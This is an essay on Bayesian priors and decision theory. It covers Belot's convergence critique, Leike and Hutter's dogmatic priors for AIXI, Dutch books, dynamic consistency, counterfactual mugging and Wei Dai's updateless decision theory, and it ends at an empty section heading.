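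In his comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day satisfies it. A prior over everything a forecaster could learn already determines how he will respond to each possible record, including a terrible one. If he has such a prior, no record gives him a reason to depart from it. Kadane added that no human could work out a prior of that kind. Human forecasters can therefore defend a change of mind by saying that they never thought the matter through, but the ideal agent that Dai criticises cannot, because it has thought everything through.

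### Certainty of finding the truth

A related theorem shows that a Bayesian about to see an endless stream of data is certain that its credence in any hypothesis about the stream will approach one if the hypothesis is true and zero if it is false. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that such theorems are a liability for Bayesianism because they require Bayesians to have this certainty, which he considers a kind of arrogance.

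Convergence can fail when the question is whether a string of bits will eventually settle into endless 0s. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to endless fair coin tosses, 1/4 to 0s from the start, 1/8 to a single toss followed by 0s, 1/16 to two tosses followed by 0s, and so on. After four 0s, its credence that the string settles is about 91 per cent. If the fifth bit is a 1, that credence drops to about 3 per cent. Nine more 0s bring it back above 90 per cent, another 1 sharply lowers it, and 19 further 0s restore it. A string that continues in this way contains infinitely many 1s, so it never settles. Yet the agent's credence that it will settle rises above 90 per cent infinitely often.

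The agent gives probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails to converge. Belot argues that for open-minded agents, such failures are nevertheless typical in the sense used in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without measuring it. For any n, however a string begins, finitely many further bits can make the agent's credence both rise above 90 per cent and fall below 10 per cent after the nth bit. Strings on which this happens for every n are therefore typical in the topological sense, and the agent fails to converge on all of them. The same construction works against the universal prior, which gives positive probability both to strings that settle and to strings that do not.

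Several philosophers and statisticians have replied. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) holds that the worry largely disappears if one considers a very large but finite number of observations. An agent can be certain of success in the limit and still give a substantial probability to being badly wrong after a million bits. The agent then looks less arrogant about any situation it will actually be in, though it remains certain about the limit.

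*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* argues that the topological standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions. In a topologically typical string, the proportion of 1s swings forever between values near zero and near one. An agent who expected what is typical in this sense would be sure, before tossing a coin, that the proportion of heads will do the same. The paper proposes that Bayesians are modest if new evidence can resolve their disagreements. This seems a better account of modesty between people, but it is little help to an agent with nobody to disagree with.

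Another reply drops countable additivity, an axiom that the convergence theorem assumes. It says that, for an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this axiom, an agent can coherently doubt that it will converge. Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, proposed "modest" credences that allow this doubt. Gong and colleagues object that such credences can be deceptive, meaning that evidence can lead the agent to certainty in a false hypothesis.

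How widespread failure is depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems for which success is topologically typical, and proves that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which success is not.

Belot has not shown that the agent will fail, since topology is no better than probability as a guide to what will happen. But his argument and Dawid's both bear on Dai's charge, because they imply that any prior, good or bad, makes an agent certain that it will succeed in the long run. The agent's confidence in its prior is therefore no evidence that the prior is good.

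### A universal prior that prevents its own correction

An agent that acts on the world sees only the results of the actions it takes, and its prior influences which actions it chooses. A weather forecaster, by contrast, sees the same evidence whatever he believes, because the weather does not depend on the forecast.

The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs, called environments, that turn its actions into observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness. AIXI gives every environment a positive weight under a universal prior and conditions on everything it has seen. It then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, weighting later rewards less than earlier ones.

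*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that some choices of universal computer make AIXI behave disastrously. Its main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy a program can compute, such as always pulling the left of two levers.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and defines a special environment, which I will call the trap. As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, the trap produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior assigns to them. If the agent ever pulls the right lever, the trap gives it a reward of 0 forever.

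A new prior can give weight 0.5 to the trap and 0.005 to the ordinary prior. It is still universal, because every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its original weight. After rescaling, the agent's credence in the trap is 0.5/0.505, or about 99 per cent.

Suppose the left lever pays 0.3 each time and the right lever would pay 1. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, the trap and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so conditioning leaves their ratio at 100 to 1 however many times it pulls. The agent expects 0.3 per cycle from the left lever and at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, from the right. It therefore pulls the left lever for ever, although a single pull of the right one would refute the trap.

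In general, Leike and Hutter's agent abandons the policy only if the expected reward from following it falls to some threshold, here 0.01, which the designer of the prior can make as small as they like. Nobody can talk the agent out of the policy by explaining that the right lever is safe either, because the explanation is one more observation, and the trap gives it the same probability as the ordinary prior does.

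Here the prior gives the true environment a positive weight, unlike in Dai's story of the aliens, where it gives the truth probability zero. AIXI also learns to predict correctly the rewards of the policy it actually follows, but it does not necessarily learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

The same paper also shows that if AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can tie it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. A dogmatic prior cannot do this to an agent that cares only about its next reward, because no threat about the future can deter it. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, for every policy there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal policy. An "indifference prior" makes all policies equally good for such an agent by using a computer that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits throughout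 its life. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from acting at all.

Hutter had suggested excluding unnatural computers by requiring that a short program translate between the chosen computer and a standard one. In the example, however, programs for the ordinary computer need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translation in the other direction takes more bits, but only about as many as are needed to describe the two-lever policy, the threshold and the ordinary computer. Leike and Hutter also point out that the requirement just moves the problem to the choice of the standard computer.

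Another remedy is to make the agent take extra exploratory actions, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal computer defines its prior. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Also, "best possible" means the best achievable from the agent's current situation, so an agent permanently trapped where there are no rewards meets the standard.

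Exploration also requires the agent to depart from expected-utility maximisation, because the test is not worth the risk according to its own prior. Refusing such a test is sometimes sensible, as when a person declines to eat an unfamiliar mushroom to test whether it is deadly. An outsider who calls the two-lever agent wrong has to explain why refusing to try the lever is less reasonable than refusing to eat the mushroom. People would answer that they have evidence about poisonous mushrooms and none about the lever, but the agent's prior does not let it draw that distinction.

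### Whether evidence removes the dependence on the computer

Defenders of the universal prior often reply that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate, which is partly true for prediction. Any two universal priors assign probability one to their forecasts eventually agreeing, but Sterkenburg notes that this does not guarantee agreement on every sequence.

The reply also applies only to the ideal prior. A machine that people could build must use a computable approximation, and by Putnam's argument in the previous section, every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. Suppose two machines use different approximations, and the second gives positive probability to the sequence that defeats the first. If that sequence appears, the second machine's forecasts become almost perfect, while the first never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half,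 so the two disagree for ever on the same evidence.

Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth drew from this. Defenders can answer the charge that the prior is uncomputable by appealing to approximations, but then they lose the guarantee of eventual agreement. If they rely on that guarantee to answer the charge that the prior is arbitrary, they must keep a prior that nobody can use.

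Sterkenburg doubts that the method deserves to be called universal. Computable estimates of M(x) only rise, but a forecast is a ratio of two such weights, so a better estimate of the denominator lowers it. The approximate forecasts converge to the right value, but they can move up and down along the way, and no step is sure to bring them closer. Someone who has to forecast today must stop at some point, and if a program decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable and no longer universal.

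A designer also learns little from the advice to approximate the universal prior. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and resource limits. He recommends that designers accept that every usable method has a bias and think hard about which bias to give it. Designers can compare priors from outside, but the machine will judge everything by the prior they pick.

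### The student who satisfies every axiom

*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his examinations, he conditions on the result. Since he gave probability zero to being anything less than brilliant, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise the depth of his ideas. He may satisfy all of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms on preference, which imply that a person acts as if maximising expected utility under a single prior, but the three economists still think he is delusional.

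The same three economists infer that coherence is not enough for rationality. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), they compare the axioms to the principle of treating equals equally, which a person can satisfy by being equally cruel to everyone. Someone who initially assigns probability zero to smoking being harmful will keep it at zero without violating any axiom, but the belief is irrational because it conflicts with the available data. On this view, rational beliefs need external coherence with evidence as well as internal coherence with each other.

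This standard is easy to apply to the student, because other people can weigh the examination results without sharing his prior. An agent with a universal prior would also conclude that he is wrong, since the hypothesis that he is an ordinary economist has positive weight and fits the results better. It is harder to say what would show that the universal prior itself is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues explain that evidence cannot help an agent choose a prior over everything, because whatever the agent learns is already among the possibilities the prior covers, so it can only help the agent choose later beliefs.

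Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, offers a test of irrationality that depends on the person. Conduct is irrational for someone if they would be uneasy or embarrassed by an analysis of it that adds no new facts and that they could have worked out themselves. People who choose differently when someone rewords a question usually don't defend their choices once they see the inconsistency, so it is irrational for them. People who play chess imperfectly are not embarrassed to learn that a perfect strategy exists, because they had no practical way of finding it.

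Gilboa acknowledges that his test is awkward when two people violate the same axiom but only one is clever enough to follow the criticism, because only the clever one then counts as irrational. He accepts this because he wants "irrational" to describe conduct that teaching could change. By the same test, Dai's agent is rational by default because no analysis can sway it, which is the conclusion Dai found so unsatisfying.

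Few analyses could change the agent's mind. An ideal agent makes no arithmetic errors to point out, it judges any rival prior by its own prior, and a new fact is not analysis under Gilboa's test. The only analysis left is a calculation of expected utility using the agent's own prior. This can never count against that prior, but it might count against the agent's rule for updating.

### Checking a model from outside

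Statisticians routinely revise their priors. Dawid cites the statistician George Box, who in 1980 described science as building a series of Bayesian models, testing each against the data and replacing it when it no longer seems to describe reality. A statistician who models a sequence of bits as independent coin tosses might count how often a 1 follows a 1. If the observed count is extremely improbable under that model, she drops it and tries one in which each bit depends on the one before it.

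This change of model is not conditioning, because the old model gave the new hypothesis probability zero, and conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. Improbability alone cannot be the reason for the change either. Any particular sequence of 100 fair tosses has a probability of 2^(−100), so the statistician must choose in advance which kinds of surprise will count. Dawid could find no clear logical principles for choosing them, but thought the general idea unavoidable.

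A strict Bayesian can answer that the statistician never fully believed her model, and that her check was a rough substitute for updating an unstated prior over many models. This is often a fair description of what people do. But it does not apply to an agent whose stated prior is its only one, and the universal prior was meant to be broad enough that the agent would have no wider prior.

A designer could nevertheless give the agent a monitor that replaces its prior if, say, at least 80 of 100 outcomes exceed figures that the agent gave them even odds of exceeding. By the calculation above, the agent thinks the chance of this is less than one in a billion. If its utility always lies between 0 and 1, the monitor lowers its expected utility by less than a billionth. The agent would rather not have the monitor, but would accept it for a very small payment.

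Such a monitor could help the forecaster who guesses too low, but not the agent with two levers, because that agent accurately forecasts what it sees and never pulls the lever that would produce a surprise.

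## When conditioning on evidence is the best plan and when it is not

An agent can use its own prior to judge an update rule, just as it can to judge a rival prior. It compares how well it expects to do if it follows that rule with how well it expects to do if it follows others. In most decision problems conditioning does at least as well as any other rule, which is one of the main reasons to think an ideal agent should condition. But the proof that conditioning does this well relies on an assumption about how the agent's payoffs depend on its plans, and that assumption is false in some problems.

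### Planning one observation at a time

Suppose that 2 per cent of the patients at a clinic have cancer. A test is positive for 90 per cent of the patients with cancer and for 10 per cent of the others. The losses are the same as in the earlier medical example, 1 for sending home a patient with cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy one. Before the test, the doctor wants a policy that covers both results.

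| Result | Chance of cancer and this result | Chance of no cancer and this result | Expected loss from treating | Expected loss from sending home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.00098 | 0.018 |
| Negative | 0.002 | 0.882 | 0.00882 | 0.002 |

The expected loss of any policy is the sum of one figure from the last two columns of each row, so the doctor can minimize it by picking the smaller figure in each row separately. That means treating after a positive result and sending the patient home after a negative one, for an expected loss of 0.00298. The expected loss would be 0.0098 if the doctor treated everybody and 0.02 if the doctor treated nobody.

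A doctor who waits for the result and then conditions makes the same choices. A positive result has probability 0.116, so the chance of cancer given a positive result is 0.018/0.116, or about 15.5 per cent. The expected loss is then about 0.008 for treating and 0.155 for sending the patient home. These losses are the figures in the top row divided by 0.116, and dividing both by the same positive number cannot change which is smaller.

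The general argument has the same form. Let w be a possibility, e an observation, π(e) the act that policy π prescribes after e, and U(a, w) the utility of doing a if w is true. The ex ante value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ_e [ Σ_{w in e} P(w) × U(π(e), w) ],

where the inner sum covers the possibilities in which the agent observes e. Each bracket contains only one part of the policy, the act π(e), so changing that act leaves all the other brackets as they were. The best policy therefore takes, for each observation, the act that makes its own bracket largest. Dividing the bracket by P(e) turns every P(w) into P(w | e), and the bracket becomes the expected utility of the act after conditioning on e.

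This saves a lot of work. A doctor with ten yes-or-no tests and two possible treatments has 1,024 combinations of results to plan for, and so 2^1024 policies to compare. Choosing a treatment for each combination separately takes only 1,024 comparisons, and the doctor can put off each one until the results are in. According to *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, expected utility is tractable because "one can forget about counterfactual events from the past".

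The argument so far shows that the agent should act as if it had conditioned, whatever it believes. If the act is to state a probability, the argument also applies to the agent's credences. Dai gave an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post in which he first described updateless decision theory. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Without ever conditioning, the agent looks for the function from past draws to stated probabilities that has the highest average score over all the possible orders of the balls.

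If r of the m remaining balls are red, the bracket for that history is proportional to (r/m) × log q + (1 − r/m) × log(1 − q), where q is the stated probability, and it is largest at q = r/m. The agent therefore says 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after a red ball, as a conditioning agent would. Its total score, with logarithms to base 2, is about −7.98 for every order of the balls, compared with −10 for always saying 1/2. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended conditioning with a similar argument about the expected accuracy of beliefs.

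The derivation makes three assumptions. First, each possibility must fall under exactly one observation, or the brackets would overlap. Second, the agent must know which observation it has made, or it could not choose a different act for each. Memory loss can deprive it of this knowledge. Third, what the agent would do after one observation must not affect the probabilities or payoffs in any other bracket, a condition that counterfactual mugging violates.

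If an observation has probability zero, its bracket equals zero whatever the agent plans. The agent in the previous section that expected either all 1s or all 0s gave alternating bits probability zero. It could plan to adopt a wider prior if it ever saw a 1 followed by a 0, and by its own calculation the plan would not lower its expected utility. An agent with a universal prior never faces this case, because it gives every finite string of observations a positive probability.

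### A Dutch book against other plans

The best-known defence of conditioning extends the first section's betting argument to bets made at different times. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain before a horse race, and that a certain horse has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it rains. The agent plans to lower the horse's chance to 50 per cent if it sees rain. A bookmaker who knows this plan, and nothing more about the weather or the horse, can offer three trades that the agent will consider fair.

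Before the weather is known, the agent pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and the horse wins, with a full refund if the day stays dry. It also pays $5 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains. If it rains, the bookmaker offers $50 for the horse ticket. The agent now gives the horse a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it accepts.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the horse | −60 + 50 | −60 + 60 |
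| Ticket on rain | −5 + 10 | −5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The agent loses $5 whatever happens. If it had planned to raise its credence above 60 per cent, the bookmaker could have reversed the trades. An agent that conditions is safe from this scheme, because it would not sell the ticket on the horse for less than $60.

This is the loss we would expect from the planning argument. The agent plans to sell a ticket for $50 when, by its initial credences, the ticket will be worth $60. It expects to make this sale half the time, so its expected loss is $5. The ticket on rain only spreads this loss evenly, so that the agent loses $5 whether or not it rains. In general, the guaranteed loss is the size of the bet times the probability of the observation times the difference between the planned credence and the credence that conditioning would give.

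If an agent departs from conditioning only after very improbable observations, a bookmaker can therefore be sure of winning very little from it. Weinstein (2012) proved a result of this kind about people who form a new model when their old one fails a statistical test. In his setting, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the absence of a Dutch book, and a person who is almost always Bayesian is vulnerable only to small Dutch books. The agent with the monitor described at the end of the previous section assigned a probability below one in a billion to the results that trigger it, so a bookmaker offering bets of $100 could be sure of winning less than a ten-millionth of a dollar.

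The Dutch book argument has force against an agent that endorses its plan, but less against someone who only foresees a lapse. A person on the way to a party may know that by midnight they will be overconfident about driving home, and a bookmaker could profit from this. But the person's present beliefs seem reasonable, including the belief that they will be overconfident later.

Other critics deny that beliefs at different times have to fit together. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality* (2025), reports that most philosophers he has argued with think of rationality as proportioning beliefs to present evidence, with past beliefs relevant only if they are part of that evidence. He finds this extremely implausible. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends a version of this view that comes from Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality, on which a person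 is not a single decision-maker across time. A bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit by trading with two strangers who disagree about a horse's chances, and nobody infers that either stranger is irrational. If the agent before the rain and the agent after it are like two strangers, the $5 loss doesn't show that either is irrational.

Someone who takes this view can still condition, on the grounds that conditional probabilities measure how well the evidence supports each hypothesis. But they cannot defend conditioning with the Dutch book argument or with most arguments from planning.

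### Dynamic consistency and separability

Economists usually defend conditioning by appealing to an agent's preferences between acts. Two conditions connect its preferences before and after it learns that some event E has occurred. Dynamic consistency requires that the agent, after learning E, still wants to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand. Separability, which economists call consequentialism, requires that its choice after learning E depends only on what happens if E is true. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, and say it is implicit in the usual practice of treating a series of choices as a single choice of a binding plan at the start.

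For an agent that maximises expected utility beforehand, the two conditions together lead to conditioning in a few steps. An act, in this setting, is a list of outcomes, one for each possibility. Suppose the agent has learned E and is comparing acts f and g. By separability, the comparison does not depend on what f and g would have yielded if E were false, so we can replace those outcomes in both acts with the same outcome, h. The altered acts differ only where E is true. By dynamic consistency, the agent must now rank them as it would have ranked them before it learned E. At that time h added the same amount to the expected utility of both, so the ranking depended only on

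Σ P(w) × U(f(w)) compared with Σ P(w) × U(g(w)), summed over the possibilities in E.

Dividing both sums by P(E) gives the expected utilities after conditioning.

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved a stronger theorem that does not assume expected utility. From a short list of axioms on preferences, mainly dynamic consistency and separability, he derived a utility function, a prior and Bayesian updating together. He also formally proved several connections between these ideas that nobody had explicitly proved without assuming some probabilities.

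An agent that meets both conditions, dynamic consistency and separability, must obey the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. The principle applies to two acts that have the same outcome if E is false, and requires that changing this shared outcome should never reverse the agent's preference between them. By dynamic consistency, the agent's preference before learning E matches its preference afterward. By separability, the later preference doesn't depend on the shared outcome. Changing that outcome therefore leaves the later preference the same and, by dynamic consistency again, the earlier one too.

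Many people violate the sure-thing principle, and for them the two conditions conflict. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Hill (2020) presents it as an investor's choice, with payoffs in millions of dollars.

| Act | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
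| g₁ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| f₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Many people prefer g₁ to f₁, because they know that g₁ pays with probability two thirds, and prefer f₂ to g₂, because they know that f₂ pays with probability one third. Suppose such a person then learns that the ball is not blue. f₁ and f₂ differ only in what they pay if the ball is blue, and so do g₁ and g₂, so separability requires the person to choose f from both pairs or g from both. Dynamic consistency requires the person to stay with g₁ in the first pair and f₂ in the second. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis 2019) states the general result that preferences sensitive to ambiguity in this way must violate either separability or dynamic consistency.

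Economists disagree about whether to give up separability or dynamic consistency. Mark Machina argued in 1989 for giving up separability, and Hanany and Klibanoff have developed update rules that do so. Others keep separability and accept that plans will change. Hill argues that neither has to be given up, because economists have formalized dynamic consistency incorrectly and a better formulation removes the conflict.

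An agent that maximises expected utility never has the preferences that cause the problem in Ellsberg's urn. Counterfactual mugging is a more serious problem for Dai's agent because the two conditions conflict there even for an agent with ordinary expected-utility preferences.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is always honest and can predict what people would do, says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Nesov stipulates that your answer will change nothing else in reality.

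Dai wrote the problem as a short computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He swapped heads and tails, so his agent has to pay on heads. The agent starts with a balance of 100 and cares only about its expected final balance.

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before the toss, planning to pay gives an expected balance 4,950 higher than planning to refuse. After the agent sees heads and conditions on it, tails has probability zero. Paying then leaves a balance of 0 and refusing leaves 100, so an agent that chooses by its new credences refuses.

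The observations in this problem divide the possibilities cleanly, and the agent knows which side of the coin it has seen. The trouble is in the sum. Written out for Dai's program, the ex ante value of a policy π is

V(π) = 1/2 × (balance after heads, given π(heads)) + 1/2 × (balance after tails, given π(heads)).

The agent's answer on heads affects both terms, because on tails Omega pays according to what the agent would have done on heads. Maximising the first term alone gains 50 in that term but loses 5,000 in the second. Conditioning on heads removes the second term. In the medical example, this kind of omission was harmless only because the doctor's decision after a positive result had no effect on patients who tested negative.

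Dai explained when an agent can safely ignore a possibility. His agent treats each way the world might be as a program that may call on the agent's decision procedure. When the agent receives an input, it can ignore any program that never calls the procedure with that input and whose results don't depend on the agent's answer. It doesn't need to set that program's probability to zero and rescale the others. In the urn example, the orders of balls that the agent has already ruled out meet both conditions. In the tails branch of counterfactual mugging, Omega never asks the agent for money, but it does predict what the agent would say if asked. Conditioning assumes that the agent's choice makes no difference to possibilities incompatible with the evidence, which is false in this case.

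Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes the same boundary in terms of which problems are fair tests of a decision rule. An agent that updates does well when its payoff depends only on what it does given the inputs it actually received, while an updateless agent also does well when its payoff depends on what it would have done given other inputs.

Paying can be better even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its prediction is right with probability r, paying has an ex ante value of 50 + 5,000r and refusing has a value of 5,100 − 5,000r, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505. Paying can also be better when the coin is biased. With a perfect predictor and a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, paying is worth 101 and refusing is worth 100.

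More realistic problems have the same structure. Suppose Bob will certainly steal $10 from Alice if she would let it go. If she would hunt him down, at a further cost to her of $50, he will take the risk only 5 per cent of the time. A policy of letting thefts go costs her $10, while a policy of retaliating costs her 5 per cent of $60, or $3 on average. Once Bob has stolen the money, retaliation raises her loss from $10 to $60, so an Alice who decides at that point lets it go. What she would do after a theft affects how likely Bob is to steal, and he needs only a fair idea of her character for this to be so.

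### How the two conditions come apart

In counterfactual mugging, dynamic consistency requires the agent to pay on heads, because paying was part of the plan it preferred beforehand. Separability requires it to refuse, because refusing then leaves it with more money. An agent that prefers the higher ex ante value and the larger balance cannot satisfy both requirements. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally choose in advance, if sure of following them, from plans that it could rationally implement step by step. For an agent that conditions and then compares balances, paying is a plan of the first kind but not the second, even if the agent knows that it will choose rationally at each step.

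This does not refute Ghirardato's theorem. The formal version of dynamic consistency compares acts that differ only where E is true, as f and g did after we replaced their other outcomes with h. Paying and refusing also differ on tails, since paying yields 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, while refusing yields 100 either way. To have two acts that differ only on heads, the agent would need a further option, such as keeping its money on heads while still collecting the prize on tails, and Omega's prediction makes that impossible. The theorem remains true of preferences over lists of outcomes, but it does not show that an agent should condition and then choose when its choice on heads also fixes what it gets on tails.

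The Dutch book argument has a similar limit, because its bookmaker's payments depend only on the weather and the race, not on what the agent would have done in different weather. If payments can also depend on that, an agent that conditions can end up worse off in every possible case. In a symmetric version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. With the same starting balance of $100, an agent that conditions and refuses always finishes with $100, while an agent that pays whichever way the coin lands always finishes with $10,000.

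*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, who draws a more radical conclusion. He thinks expected-utility maximisation is a mistake, because every argument for it that he knows assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". This fairly describes the argument from separability, where the sure-thing principle depends on that assumption. But the calculation that recommends paying in counterfactual mugging is also an expected-utility calculation, made with the prior. The example shows that an agent can maximise expected utility over policies without maximising it again after each observation. It doesn't settle whether the agent should want to maximise expected utility over policies once separability is abandoned.

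### What the agent can work out before the toss

In ordinary problems, free information never lowers the ex ante value of the best policy, because the agent can always ignore it. The doctor's test, for example, cuts the expected loss from 0.0098, for treating everybody, to 0.00298. In counterfactual mugging, information can hurt an agent that conditions. If Omega required an answer before the agent saw the coin, and based its prediction on that answer, the agent would agree to pay and could expect 5,050. If the agent sees the coin first, it expects only 100. The agent would therefore gain up to 4,950 in expectation from not seeing the coin, or from being able to make a binding promise before the toss.

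These figures are based on the assumption that Omega's prediction depends on the policy the agent chooses. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause accepts that assumption if it can promise before Omega examines it. If Omega has already made its prediction, such an agent sees no benefit in promising, even though it does not yet know how the coin landed. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of what Omega predicted would still promise then, and would change its mind only after seeing heads.

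A Bayesian agent can realise that updating is sometimes wrong, contrary to Dai's charge, if it considers the question before the toss. Using only its own prior and utilities, it can compare conditioning with a rule that pays and see that conditioning does worse by 4,950. It would then rewrite its own decision procedure if it could.

After the agent has seen heads, the same kind of calculation supports conditioning, since a rule that pays Omega would now cost it 100. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears about the game when Omega asks for the money. An agent that examines its update rule only when a problem arises, using the credences it has by then, would find no fault in the rule. An ideal agent could have ranked every complete plan before it had any evidence, including plans for meeting Omega, and the best would have been one that pays. But if it conditions on everything it has learned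 since, it no longer has a reason to follow that plan.

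## How updateless decision theory chooses

Under updateless decision theory, or UDT, an agent keeps its reason to pay Omega because it never changes the weights it initially gives to possible worlds. Its observations affect what it does, but not how much each world counts when it chooses. Dai put the theory together in 2009 from ideas being discussed on an online forum, because Yudkowsky had not yet published a related theory. Arbital lists Nesov as co-inventor.

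### Choosing one output

*Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a computer program, S. The program receives a string X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory inputs, and must return a string Y. Telling the agent to run S doesn't help, because the problem is to work out what S should be. Dai therefore asks what difference it would make if S returned Y instead of some other string Z when given X.

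Some of the consequences are certain. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y instead of Z, and someone who knows the rest of that program can trace what happens next. Dai regards the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent does not know which program its universe is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over their execution histories. An execution history is a complete record of one program's run.

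McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the procedure formally in 2011. Let E be a combination of execution histories, one for each program on the list. On receiving X, the agent calculates for each possible output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all combinations E,

and returns the output with the highest total. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities sum to one. Dai calls the subroutine that supplies them the agent's "mathematical intuition".

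The utility function covers all the programs together because an agent might care about combinations of outcomes across them. Someone who wants Bach's music to survive in at least one of two worlds cares less about its survival in the first if it survives in the second. An agent without such preferences needs only a weight for each program and a utility for each program's history. These weights serve as a prior, although one can also read them as how much the agent cares about each world.

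As a toy example, suppose the agent sees a red or a green light and must answer "left" or "right". The list contains three worlds.

| World | Weight | Light | Payoff if the agent answers left to red | Payoff if it answers right to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1/2 | Red | 10 | 0 |
| P2 | 1/4 | Red | 0 | 12 |
| P3 | 1/4 | Green | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | | 7 | 5 |

When the light is red, the updateless agent answers "left". An agent that conditions would first eliminate P3, which raises the probability of P1 to 2/3 and that of P2 to 1/3. It would then find expected payoffs of about 6.67 for "left" and 4 for "right", so it would also answer "left". The two agents agree because P3 adds the same amount, 2, to both totals in the table.

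Now suppose in P3 the agent receives a further 20 if it would have answered "right" to a red light. The total for "right" rises to 10 and the total for "left" stays at 7, so the updateless agent switches to "right". The agent that conditions still answers "left", because it ruled out P3 when it saw the red light. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure.

### Logical dependence

In the altered example, what happens in P3 depends on an answer that the agent never gives there. This is possible if P3 also runs S on the input "red" and uses the result to set the payoff. P3 could instead contain a different program, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input. Changing what S returns would then also change what S′ returns, and Dai calls the effects of this the logical consequences of the choice. The choice can also have logical consequences if S′ returns only the first bit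 of S's output, or matches S on only some inputs.

Anyone who sees a pocket calculator display 391 for 17 × 23 knows what a calculator from a different manufacturer will display for the same problem, though no signal passes between them. An updateless agent treats its decision as the output of a calculation, and it takes into account every place where that calculation, or one that mirrors it, occurs.

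Dai's program for counterfactual mugging does not show how Omega's predictor works, so the agent has to examine the predictor and judge how closely its output follows S. If that output did not depend on S, the agent would have no reason to pay.

Writing counterfactual mugging as two slightly different programs reveals a serious objection to the treatment of mirrors. In the first program, Omega's predictor calls S, while in the second it calls T, a separate piece of code that in fact gives the same answers as S. Whatever S actually returns, the agent ends up with the same balance in both programs. But the programs can lead us to different views of what would have happened if S had returned something else. In the first, the prediction would have been different. In the second, one could hold T fixed while varying S, and then paying only loses $100. Causal decision theorists, who think an agent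 should consider only what its act would cause, hold predictions fixed in this way. Choosing the first program therefore seems to assume the answer that the theory was supposed to provide.

A defender of UDT can reply that a good mathematical intuition would identify T as a mirror of S and treat the two programs alike. This removes the dependence on how the problem was written down, but it does not settle the dispute with the causal decision theorist, who can agree that T and S always match and still deny that T would have been different if S had been.

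### Learning without conditioning

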